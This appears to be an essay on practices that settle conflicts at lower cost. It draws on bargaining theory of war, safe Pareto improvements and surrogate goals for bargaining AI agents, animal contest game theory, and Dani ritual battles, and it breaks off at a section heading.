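# Human and animal precedents for settling conflicts at lower cost

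## Why costly fights are hard to replace

Animals, people and states often settle disputes without an all-out fight. Red deer stags roar at one another, and many walk away without locking antlers. Armies have let two champions fight while everyone else watched. Kin groups have accepted payment for a killing instead of killing in return, and governments have handed border disputes to arbitrators. These are all conflict substitutes, practices that settle or continue a dispute with smaller losses than the fight they replace.

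Costly fights are still surprisingly common, given that such practices exist. Political scientists have worked hardest to explain why, focusing on war. Their answers apply fairly well to smaller fights, since little in them depends on the fighters being states.

### The puzzle of costly fighting

Both sides in a war would have been better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took the central puzzle to be what stops them from agreeing on it beforehand. He did not think it enough to say that a government expected to gain more from the war than it would lose, because even then the fighting would use up resources that the two sides could have divided in a bargain.

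In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, but either can start a war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if the whole stake is worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer a peaceful split when A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

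The result rests on three modest assumptions. Each side has a true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders do not prefer an even chance of winning everything to a guaranteed half, and the stake can be divided finely enough. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders whose biases blind them to the costs of war and leaders who collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thought both were important in practice. The second group matters a good deal for older practices, because a king who decided on war while his infantry did the dying might have rejected a substitute that suited them.

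### How the bargain fails

Fearon identified three reasons sensible parties can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

The most familiar reason is private information. Each side knows things about its own army, or its willingness to fight, that the other does not. If both players in the $100 game are certain of winning, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give $80 to both. Comparing evidence could correct their expectations, but a side that wants a better deal gains by sounding stronger or more determined than it is, and the other side knows that. Fearon proved a version of this for a simple game in which one state makes a demand and the other, whose costs of war are private, gives in or fights. Letting the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for changes neither the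 demand nor the risk of war, provided that the announcement is free and the first state does not choose its demands at random.

In July 1914 the German foreign secretary discounted Russian warnings before they arrived, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Claims about military strength are also hard to make believable, as the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan shows. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and he had good grounds, because Japanese intelligence on the Russian forces was far better than Russia's on the Japanese. Japan could not use this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia prevent it. Actions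 that a weaker or less determined party would not dare to take, such as mobilising troops, do persuade an opponent, but they carry a real risk of war.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish two kinds of secret in *Causes of War*, a survey of formal work on war. When the parties know each other's strength but not how much each minds fighting, a division in proportion to strength suits everyone, and a mediator who proposes it can keep the peace. When strength itself is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if treaties are binding. Strong parties will fight unless they get large shares, and weak parties will pretend to be strong unless claiming a large share carries some risk of war. A substitute for fighting that awards the prize by strength therefore needs a test that a weak party cannot pass by pretending.

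Commitment problems can arise even between parties who know everything about each other. Both would prefer some deal to fighting, but one of them will later gain by breaking it, and the other knows this. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter betrayal either, because the victim will be dead and unable to retaliate.

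Shifts in power have the same effect more slowly. A rising state would like to promise a declining one that it will not press its advantage later, but the declining state does not believe it and attacks while it can. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large the shift must be. If war destroys a fraction d of the stake, and one side's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the other side prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, provided it cares enough about the future. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Land can cause the same problem when holding it makes a state stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the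 Winter War followed.

Powell thought commitment problems explain long wars better than hidden information does. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But disputants can usually pay one another, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Fearon noted that Mafia families have avoided internal wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery. He suspected that when states do not use such methods, the reason is domestic politics and convention, and seldom the stake itself.

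Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation. A war over a territory that must go whole to one side gives each side some chance of winning it but destroys part of its value. Drawing lots at the same odds would give each side the same chance without the destruction, so both would prefer it. If they fight anyway, it must be because they cannot trust the loser of the draw to abide by it. Powell compared this to a contract dispute. Both parties would prefer binding arbitration to an expensive trial if their chances were about the same, but they would gain little from arbitration if the loser could go to court afterwards.

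Baliga and Sjöström accept the point about commitment and add that pride and ideology can rule out a coin toss in the first place. That seems right, and it limits how far Powell's argument applies. People who must live with the result may find one procedure less acceptable than another, even if both have the same odds and do the same damage. Some of the ceremony around real substitutes for fighting may exist because a bare lottery would offend them.

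### A contest in place of a war

Powell's lottery is already a conflict substitute in outline. The arithmetic is worth doing for an unequal pair, since most pairs are unequal.

Suppose two parties, A and B, each value a prize at 100. War would do 20 worth of damage to each, and A would win with probability 0.7. War is therefore worth 50 to A (70 less 20) and 10 to B (30 less 20). Together they can expect only 60, because the fighting destroys 40. If the prize can be divided, any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 90 leaves both better off than war.

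Suppose the prize is not divisible, and someone proposes a contest, such as dice, a wrestling match or a judge's ruling, that costs nothing and that A wins with probability q. The contest is worth 100q to A and 100(1 − q) to B. A wants at least 50, so q must be at least 0.5. B wants at least 10, so q can be no more than 0.9. At either end of that range one party is indifferent, so a fair coin is only just good enough for A. The contest can measure something quite different from military strength and still be acceptable to both sides, as long as its odds are not too far from those of the war. If the contest costs each party 10, the range shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and if it costs each party 20, only the exact odds of the war are acceptable to both.

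This is the *entry condition*: each side expects to do at least as well from the substitute as from the full fight.

Getting both parties to enter a contest is easier than getting the loser to accept the result. Suppose A, the stronger party, loses at dice. It gets nothing, but its army is intact and a war is still worth an expected 50 to it. If B loses instead, a war is still worth an expected 10 to it. The result will hold only if the loser would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from the war, which means at least 50 for A or 10 for B. The *acceptance condition* is that the loser does better by accepting the result than by starting the full fight afterwards. This condition is harder to satisfy for the stronger party because it expects to gain more from a war.

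A side may also refuse to enter a contest if it expects the other side not to accept the result. Suppose A wins the contest with probability 0.7, the same odds as in the war, and the penalty for breaking the result is large enough to deter B but is only 30 for A. If A loses, it goes to war anyway, because a war worth 50 less the penalty of 30 is still better than nothing. B then gets a war worth 10 to it, even though it won the contest. Since B has only a three-in-ten chance of winning, the contest is worth 3 to it, compared with 10 for fighting at the outset, so it refuses to take part. If A could bind itself to accept a loss, B would take part, and A would get a contest worth 70 instead of a war worth 50.

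Several things can deter a party from breaking the result of a contest. Someone outside the dispute may punish it, which is called third-party enforcement. Allies may desert a loser who fights on. The terms of the contest may also leave the loser weaker, if it has handed over hostages or lost its best fighter.

A contest may also need no enforcer if it changes what the loser believes. Suppose neither side is sure who would win a war, but both put A's chance at 0.7. They hold a genuine trial of strength, which A has a five-in-six chance of winning. If A wins, both sides raise their estimate of A's chance in a war to 0.8, and if A loses, they lower it to 0.2. (Weighted by the likelihood of each result, these estimates average 0.7.) Either way, the loser now expects to gain 20 from a war and lose 20 in fighting it, so it has nothing to gain by fighting on. Learning an opponent's strength or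 resolve from signals or limited fighting, before risking serious harm, is called *assessment*. A coin toss doesn't have this effect, because its result gives no information about who would win a war.

### The Demand Game

The same difficulty has come up in thinking about AI systems that bargain on someone's behalf. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing disastrous conflict between such systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda: two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. One response is to make the resulting clash less harmful without touching the demands. A *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. (A Pareto improvement is economists' term for a change that makes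 nobody worse off; the word "safe" means that nobody has to forecast how the bargaining would have gone.)

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is better whatever the other side does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the invaded country −5. Left to themselves, both commissions therefore send armies. If both also demand the desert, they go to war and each country gets −3.

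The parliaments can improve on this without guessing what their commissions will do. Each tells its commission not to raise an army and to choose only whether its leader will demand or refrain. A clash between the two leaders does no damage and is worth 1 to each country. But each parliament also tells its commission to treat the clash as if it were as bad as war, for instance by setting the commissioners' reward for it at −3.

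| Choices | Countries' payoffs with armies | Commissions' payoffs without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To the commissions, the unarmed game is the armed game with new labels, so they should choose as they would have before. Oesterheld and Conitzer state this as an assumption, and they also assume that a commission never picks an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. The size of the saving depends on how often the two sides clash. In the armed game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands a quarter of the time, so war occurs one time in sixteen. Switching to the unarmed game raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The argument holds at any frequency of clashes, because a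 clash now yields 1 instead of −3 and all other payoffs stay the same.

The false −3 keeps a commission from demanding every time. Without it, the commission would know that a clash leaves its country with 1. Demanding would then bring 1 or 2 and refraining only 0 or 1, so both commissions would always demand and both countries would always end at 1. A country that would have got 2, because its neighbour would have backed down, would be worse off than before, and the change would no longer be safe. This is a small case of *moral hazard*, which means making higher demands or taking more risks because failure does less harm. A higher cost of war can also make war more likely, as in one of the models that Baliga and Sjöström present, where each side expects the other to concede more and so is readier to challenge it. In both cases, a change in the cost of a clash changes the bargaining, unless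 the bargainers' own incentives stay fixed.

The story also depends heavily on its instructions being public and binding, with each taking effect only if the other parliament has given the same one. A country whose neighbour has raised no army can send its own and get 5. Keeping to the arrangement brings it 2 at best and 0 at worst, so the penalty for breaking it would have to be between 3 and 5, depending on how the bargaining came out. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that something like a contract meets this acceptance condition, and they work on the rest.

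A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. It is a new, otherwise unimportant goal that someone gives an agent so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner values. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version, an agent designs a successor that cares slightly more about the new goal than about the original one. An extortionist then does best to threaten the new goal, and carrying out the threat destroys nothing that mattered to anyone before. The successor has to give in to such threats about as readily as it would have given in to threats against the original goal. If it gives in less readily, the extortionist goes back to threatening the original goal, and if it gives in more readily, the owner loses more through concessions. The commissions' dread of a harmless meeting between leaders works in much the same way, and the Center calls the Demand Game something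 like a surrogate goal on both sides at once.

Another of the Center's examples is simulated conflict, in which AIs bargain as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, honour the outcome of a simulated war. This resembles single combat, which the Center names as a historical precedent for SPIs, along with counting coup, the practice among Plains Indians of winning honour by touching an enemy. The agenda covers the two precedents in half a line and promises a discussion of "important disanalogies". One is that an army whose champion has lost still has its weapons. How useful the precedents are depends on what fight each practice replaced, what harm it did to the people or animals who took part, why the losers accepted the result, and what happened when they did not.

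## Animal contests: display, assessment and limited fighting

Fights between animals of the same species usually end without serious injury. Male snakes of many species wrestle for mates without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

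Such restraint must benefit the restrained animal itself, because natural selection works mainly through differences between individuals. If one snake in a population of wrestlers used its fangs, it would win more mates, and its offspring would inherit the habit. The species might eventually suffer, but by then few wrestlers would be left. Competition between whole groups could in principle protect a habit that handicaps its owner, but only in rather special circumstances, and restraint is too common for that to explain it. Biologists long thought that restraint existed for the good of the species. Julian Huxley argued that dangerous fighting was rare because it would threaten the species' survival, and Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, trace the same idea to Konrad Lorenz's book *On Aggression*.

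### Retaliation

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used a computer model to test whether natural selection acting on individuals could produce limited fighting. Two equally strong animals took turns to move. At each turn an animal could use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous one such as biting, or retreat. A dangerous move had a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreated. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. If it escaped serious injury, it also gained up to 20 points for a short contest.

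They compared five strategies. Hawk used dangerous tactics until it won or suffered a serious injury. Mouse never used them and fled as soon as its opponent did. Bully attacked opponents that fought conventionally, but returned to conventional tactics if they struck back and fled if they struck again. Retaliator fought conventionally unless attacked, and then replied in kind. Prober-Retaliator behaved in much the same way, except that it tried a dangerous move about one time in twenty and kept going if the opponent did not hit back. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings, with these average payoffs:

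| Opponent | Payoff to Mouse | Payoff to Hawk | Payoff to Bully | Payoff to Retaliator | Payoff to Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Two Hawks average −19.5 each, because one generally wins 60 while the other loses 100. Two Retaliators average 29.0 each, roughly half the value of a win, and neither gets hurt. A Hawk among Retaliators averages −18.1, almost as bad as a Hawk among Hawks, so a few Hawks appearing in a population of Retaliators would leave fewer offspring and die out.

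Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy that resists invasion in this way an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. Once nearly every animal follows it, no rare alternative can do better. If E(J, I) is the payoff to an animal playing J against one playing I, then I is an ESS when, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and I does better against J than J does against itself. The second condition covers a newcomer that does as well as the residents while it is rare and might spread by chance. Hawk is not an ESS, because Mouse and Bully both do better than Hawk in a population of Hawks.

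In the table, a Retaliator that meets a Hawk averages −22.3, the worst payoff of all, while a Mouse that runs away from one gets 19.5. Retaliation succeeds only because Hawks are rare where most animals retaliate. Where nobody attacks, Mouse and Retaliator both score 29.0, so selection does not stop Mice from accumulating, and Retaliator narrowly fails the strict definition of an ESS. Restraint lasts in this model as long as enough animals are ready to fight back. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, Prober-Retaliator does better than Retaliator. On the same payoffs, Bully overtakes Retaliator when Mice make up about a quarter of a population otherwise made up of Retaliators, and Hawk does so when they make up nearly half.

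Gale and Eaves, geneticists at Birmingham, questioned the numbers in 1975. They found another stable outcome when they left out some of the five strategies (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023, *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*). The published payoffs do allow one. In a population of about 58 per cent Hawks and 42 per cent Bullies, both types average 20.4, and each of the other three strategies would do worse. Retaliators would average only about 11, so a few of them could not spread. The simulation therefore showed that limited fighting can sustain itself, but not that it will evolve from any starting point.

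Whether limited fighting is stable also depends on how dangerous the weapons are and what a loser can expect afterwards. If the chance of injury per dangerous move rises from 0.10 to 0.90, whoever strikes first usually wins before the other can reply, and Hawk becomes an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Hawk also does best if retreating unhurt carries the same penalty as a serious injury, as it might for an animal that fights only one battle in its life. Heavier penalties for injury favour caution. Maynard Smith and Price mention a penalty of 500 as suitable for a long-lived species with many chances to mate.

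Price knew the theory of nuclear deterrence well and had once contracted to write a book on the Cold War. According to Leimar and McNamara, the Retaliator strategy seems to have come from the deterrence literature. The 1973 paper cites none of that literature, but it does compare animals' separation of conventional from dangerous tactics with the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Snakes could probably evolve a rule against using their fangs at all more easily than a rule to bite only up to a certain intensity. Cats can hardly fight without teeth and claws, but their fights may stay limited because they must escalate through many small steps to reach the most dangerous level.

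### Stable but wasteful

In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled inventing a simpler game, Hawk–Dove, in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was popular. Two animals compete for a prize worth V, and an animal that loses a real fight is injured, which reduces its payoff by C. A Hawk fights, a Dove displays and leaves if its opponent attacks, and no animal retaliates.

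If the prize is worth 50 (V) and an injury subtracts 100 (C), two Hawks that meet average −25 each, since each has an even chance of winning 50 or losing 100. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 50 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves average 25 each. If a fraction p of the population plays Hawk, a Hawk can expect −25p + 50(1 − p) and a Dove 25(1 − p). These are equal when p is one half, and in general when p = V/C. Hawks do better than Doves when p is below this value and worse when it is above.

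At the stable point, the animals average 12.5 each. If all played Dove, they would average 25, but that population would be unstable because a single Hawk would get 50 from every contest. Natural selection therefore produces only partial restraint, which leaves the animals with half the payoff they would get if all played Dove.

Making injuries milder can leave the animals worse off. If the loss from an injury falls from 100 to 60, five-sixths of the animals play Hawk and the average payoff drops to about 4. At 50, all of them play Hawk and gain nothing on average. The loss has to fall below 25 before the animals are better off than they were at 100. As each fight becomes less harmful, selection makes fights more common, which is moral hazard without any bargaining or calculation. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (2024) points out that the classic game explains how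 often animals escalate but takes the loss from an escalated fight as given, although inefficient weapons are part of the restraint that needs explaining.

### Reading an opponent's strength

These models assume that the contestants are equally strong, which real animals seldom are. Geoff Parker had spent his doctorate watching male dung flies struggle over females on cattle droppings, where one male was often plainly larger or already had hold of the female. He had a draft paper on contests when the 1973 article appeared. The news depressed him, but he noticed that his emphasis was different. In his account, published in 1974, animals use the conventional part of a fight to assess each other.

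The Hawk–Dove payoffs show why display prevents so much injury. If the winner of a fight gains 50 and the loser suffers an injury valued at −100, an animal with probability p of winning can expect 50p − 100(1 − p). That is positive only if p is above two-thirds. If display shows that one animal has a three-in-four chance of winning, the fight is worth 12.5 to it and −62.5 to the other. The weaker animal does better to leave, so no judge or outside punishment is needed to enforce the result. But if display shows that they are evenly matched, a fight is worth −25 to each, and each still wants the other to leave first. Parker expected escalation in such cases, when the contestants are too similar for a harmless test to separate them.

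Red deer stags go through such a sequence in the autumn rut, when they compete for groups of females. Clutton-Brock and colleagues described it in 1979 from their work on the Scottish island of Rum. Rival stags first roar at each other. If neither leaves, they may walk side by side, and only then lock antlers and push. The early stages are less risky but give a less accurate impression of strength, and closely matched stags are the most likely to reach the last stage.

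Enquist and Leimar turned this into a formal model, the sequential assessment game. Each round of a contest gives both animals a rough reading of their relative strength, much as one measurement from a sample gives a rough idea of the average. An animal gives up when its accumulated readings make it sure enough that it is the weaker one. Contests between unequal animals therefore end early, while near-equals go on to tactics that are more tiring or dangerous but also more informative. Enquist and colleagues staged fights between males of a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, and found broadly this pattern. The pattern isn't universal, since the fights of some species have no clear stages.

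Weapons have changed to suit display and limited fighting. In many groups of animals, early horns and tusks were small, sharp and very dangerous. Later ones became larger and more elaborate, which rivals can judge at a distance or use for pushing and butting. Leimar and McNamara take this history as evidence that assessment matters more than the threat of dangerous retaliation in these groups.

Funnel-web spiders, which Susan Riechert studied for decades, assess each other's weight when they fight over webs. Early in a contest they vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider then retreats. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) reports that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. The lead doesn't make the spider stronger; its opponent retreats because the vibrations have misled it about the spider's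 weight. In nature the vibrations are a reliable guide because a spider has few ways to fake its weight.

Riechert and Peter Hammerstein also tried to measure what winning and losing were worth to these spiders in the wild. The theory closely fitted a population in desert grassland but not one beside a river, where food was easier to find. They suggested that interbreeding with spiders from elsewhere had kept the riverside population from adapting fully. There is genetic evidence of such mixing, but this kind of explanation can also be used to defend a theory when its predictions fail.

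It is harder to tell whether the animals compare themselves with each other. Under *mutual assessment*, each contestant compares its strength with its opponent's. Under *self-assessment*, it knows only its own condition and continues until it reaches its limit. The stronger animal usually wins either way because it can keep going for longer, so the outcome doesn't distinguish the two, but the length of the contest may. Mutual assessment predicts short contests between unequal opponents, because the weaker animal soon recognizes its disadvantage and gives up. Under self-assessment, the length depends on the weaker animal's reserves, however strong its opponent is.

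Experiments on many species have confirmed that contests tend to end sooner when the opponents are more unequal, as mutual assessment predicts, but American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* describes an exception among damselflies. The male with less fat gave way in more than 90 per cent of aerial duels, yet James Marden found no such tendency. Critics of the sequential assessment game doubt that mutual assessment is realistic for many other contests. Mutual assessment saves more effort, because an animal that recognises a stronger opponent can leave while it is still fresh, whereas one that knows only its own condition has to wear itself out before it gives up.

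### Honest signals and bluff

A weak stag would benefit a good deal from sounding strong. Leimar and McNamara nonetheless regard it as well established that roaring gives reliable information about size or strength, because a weak animal either couldn't imitate a strong one or would lose more than it gained by doing so. Rivals bargaining over a prize need this kind of test when they can't see each other's strength, as Baliga and Sjöström found for states.

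Claims about determination are easier to fake. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, considered contests in which each animal announces how long it will persist, and the one that announces the shorter time leaves at once. Every animal would then announce that it will persist forever, and the announcements would become worthless, like the free declarations in Fearon's game. Enquist (1985) concluded instead that bluffing carries its own penalty, because an animal that pretends to care more than it does may be attacked by an opponent that really does care. Observations of birds partly support him, since more motivated birds tend to use stronger threats. But birds also produce long and varied sequences of threats that neither theory explains well.

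An animal may gain by looking like a Hawk, because the best reply to a Hawk in the 1973 table is to run away. Maynard Smith and Price thought this might be why some threat displays resemble uncontrollable fury. If every animal gives the same display, however, selection will favour those that ignore it. They suggested that male elephants have a more convincing signal in musth, a periodic state in which a bull becomes dangerously aggressive and a dark fluid runs down its face from glands at the temples. Other elephants avoid a bull in musth, and Maynard Smith and Price believed that no calm elephant could fake the fluid.

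Some signals of strength seem easy to produce. In certain birds, differences in plumage brightness can settle a contest, and biologists call such marks *badges of status*. A few dark feathers can't be hard to grow, so why don't all weak animals grow them? One answer is that other animals test whether the badge is accurate. Tibbetts and Dale reported such a case in 2004 among paper wasps, whose black facial markings go with size and dominance. They altered the markings of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers whose faces had kept their natural pattern. False badges thus draw more aggression than honest ones, and the marks can stay informative as long as other wasps check them.

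### Contests that reveal nothing

Two animals may also compete through a harmless display that is a poor guide to which would win a fight. The contest ends when one gives up, and the other wins. The 1973 paper included a model of such contests, now known as the *war of attrition*, and Maynard Smith examined it more fully the following year. In the model, the time spent displaying is a loss to both animals, including the winner.

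The stable strategy is to stay for an unpredictable time. No fixed time can be stable, because an animal that stays slightly longer than everyone else will beat them all, and once staying times become too long an animal does better to leave at once. If the prize is worth v and x is the cost an animal is prepared to bear, then x follows the distribution p(x) = (1/v)e<sup>−x/v</sup>, so most contestants give up fairly soon and a few persist for a very long time. Contests between Siamese fighting fish fit this rather well. They vary greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behave much alike until near the end.

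The average net gain from such a contest is zero, because each animal wins half the time, which is worth v/2, and uses up v/2 by displaying. The animals do not starve, since v is only the advantage of winning over losing and looking elsewhere. Neither animal gets hurt, but together they use up the whole value of the prize. A group would do best if its members gave up after a very short random time, but an animal that did so would lose to any neighbour that waited longer.

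Maynard Smith observed that rational beings in this position would toss a coin and the loser would leave. He then showed that animals could achieve much the same result if they could see some difference between them, even an irrelevant one. Suppose the first to arrive is always prepared to spend more than the prize is worth, and the second always leaves immediately. A latecomer that stayed to compete would lose more than it could gain, so the rule needs no outside enforcement. The opposite rule, under which owners always yield to newcomers, would be just as stable. Powell's lottery between states needed something to hold the loser to the result. In these animal contests, the loser accepts the result because it rightly expects that the winner will not back down.

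The speckled wood butterfly at first seemed to prove him right. Males hold sunlit patches of forest floor, where they wait for females. Nick Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to move in, and released the first one. The new owner won every time, usually after the two males had flown together briefly. But later observers found that an owner that had left for a while typically retook its patch after a contest when it returned. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests for it and were more likely to win.

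Maynard Smith still held in 1989 that ownership would settle contests even if the territory were worth no more to its owner than to anyone else. Leimar and McNamara think that owners usually win because they are stronger or have more reason to want the territory. Parker, as a naturalist, doubts that animals often rely on arbitrary rules, though he accepts the proof that they could in theory. The butterfly evidence supports these doubts, and strength and need repeatedly turn out to matter in real contests.

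### Fighting to the death

Some animals fight without restraint. Young honeybee queens that emerge in the same colony fight until only one is left alive, even though they are probably sisters, because at most one can inherit the colony. In some fig wasp species, wingless males fight savagely over the females inside a single fig. Across species, their injuries are worse where fewer females emerge.

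Theories based on individual advantage predict such cases, which are hard to explain by the good of the species. In 1990, Enquist and Leimar argued that lethal fighting should evolve when the prize is large compared with everything the animal could expect to gain afterwards. In the extreme case, an animal that loses will never reproduce even if it survives, so even a much weaker contestant should fight rather than retreat. Male bowl and doily spiders are close to this case because females' webs are hard to find. Leimar and colleagues fitted a version of the sequential assessment game to the spiders' fights and successfully predicted which would end in a deadly injury and which in one male giving up.

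These animals also have different weapons. Deer antlers have become tools for pushing, while the stings of queen bees and the jaws of male fig wasps are still efficient for killing.

Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's future prospects, rather than the threat of retaliation, determine how dangerous its fights will be. This corrects the emphasis of the 1973 paper more than its logic, since Maynard Smith and Price had themselves found that Hawk wins when retreating is as bad as being injured. Retaliation still matters in their model, because a Hawk gets a payoff of 80 per contest against Mice, which do not retaliate. But a threat of injury deters only an animal with future prospects to lose. The acceptance condition fails for a honeybee queen because nothing her rival could do to her would be worse than accepting defeat.

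### Onlookers

Animals often fight where others can see or hear them, and the onlookers may use what they learn. This can benefit a group, because once its members have established who dominates whom, they can settle later disputes over food or mates without another fight. But onlookers also give animals a reason to fight, since winning in front of them can build a reputation.

In *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, Johnstone (2001) added a third type of player to the Hawk–Dove game, an eavesdropper that gives way to an opponent it has just seen win and attacks one it has just seen lose. Some eavesdropping is advantageous whenever the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the prize, and it is most common when injuries are relatively severe. This behaviour keeps the eavesdropper away from opponents likely to fight back. It also makes winning more valuable, since a victory brings the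 prize and easier opponents later.

If a prize is worth 50 points and an injury loses 100, half the animals play Hawk, and two Hawks meet in a quarter of all contests. If being seen to win adds 20 points to the value of a victory, the share of Hawks rises to 70 per cent and two Hawks meet in 49 per cent of contests. Johnstone's model includes the fights that eavesdroppers avoid, which this simple calculation leaves out, and eavesdropping can still increase violence overall, as Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reported when the paper came out.

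*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (2012) extended the model to populations in which opponents may be relatives. Eavesdropping still generally made both aggression and serious fights more frequent. Among distant relatives, serious fights increased less than the rise in aggression would suggest, because eavesdroppers backed down. At intermediate degrees of relatedness, aggressive animals met one another more often than they would by chance, which outweighed the effect of eavesdroppers backing down. Among close relatives, the whole population became Doves, so there were no fights to observe.

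Real audiences can have a similar effect. *A community context for aggression?* (2021), a study of territorial aggression in two species of the tit family, cites several earlier findings that males may fight more fiercely when a female is watching. The males may be responding to what they could gain from the female as much as to what rivals will remember, so this does not confirm Johnstone's mechanism. In both cases, however, the contestants are competing for more than the disputed object, and making a loss public can make the loser less willing to walk away.

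## Restrained warfare in small-scale societies

Some human societies have also fought prearranged battles in front of onlookers, with few deaths. The best-known case is the Dani, who grew sweet potatoes and kept pigs in the Baliem Valley, in the highlands of western New Guinea. A Harvard expedition lived among them in 1961, and the film its leader, Robert Gardner, shot there made their battles a standard example of restrained war.

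About 50,000 Dani lived in the valley, in a dozen or so alliances that were all potential enemies of one another. The expedition stayed with the Wilihiman-Walalua, a confederation of about 1,000 people within an alliance of about 5,000 led by Gutelu. Their main enemies, the Widaia, lived on the other side of a swamp.

### Battles by appointment

*Gardens of War* (Gardner and Heider, 1969) describes how a war leader started a battle by sending men to the frontier early in the morning to shout a challenge across no man's land. The other side could refuse but seldom did. The warriors then ate, rubbed themselves with pig fat and put on their plumes. Fighting began only when both armies were ready, usually around noon.

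The fighting came in bursts of ten or fifteen minutes, perhaps ten to twenty a day. Several hundred men might turn up, but only a few dozen on each side fought at any one time. The rest smoked, gossiped and watched from low hills, and boys too young to fight watched from further back. A youth who didn't want to fight suffered no penalty, though he was unlikely to become an important leader. During the pauses the two sides shouted insults, often personal, and both laughed at the good ones. Rain usually stopped the fighting, and once both armies stopped to throw sticks and stones at a passing bird.

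Heider (1970), the expedition's anthropologist, wrote *The Dugum Dani*, which became the main English account of these people. A later summary by Heider, quoted in *The History of the Culture of War*, lists nine battles in five and a half months, with no deaths during the fighting. Some wounded men died afterwards. Roscoe (2011), in *Dead Birds*, used the expedition's records to estimate that a warrior had about a 6 per cent chance of injury in each battle, and that deaths averaged no more than about 0.4 per battle.

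Raids were less restrained. A dozen or more men crept through the scrub towards enemy gardens, hoping to catch someone alone. Raiders killed six men and boys in the same months. (Heider's summary counts nine raids and Roscoe counts seven.) After the Widaia stabbed a small boy named Weake to death, fourteen men set out to avenge him. A sentry spotted them, and the Widaia let them walk between two hidden groups before attacking. Thirteen escaped, but a youth named Yonokma had an arrow in his knee and could not run. The Widaia killed him and gave up his body that evening.

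The Dani believed that the ghosts of their dead would send sickness, accidents and crop failures until someone killed an enemy in return, so one death led to the next. The battles did not settle the conflict. Neither side gained land or gave up a claim, so the condition that the loser accept the result hardly applied. Gardner and Heider estimated that battles and raids killed ten to twenty people a year on each side, including those who died of infected wounds. Heider calculated from family histories that war had caused about 16 per cent of all deaths over the previous two generations.

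### The attack of June 1966

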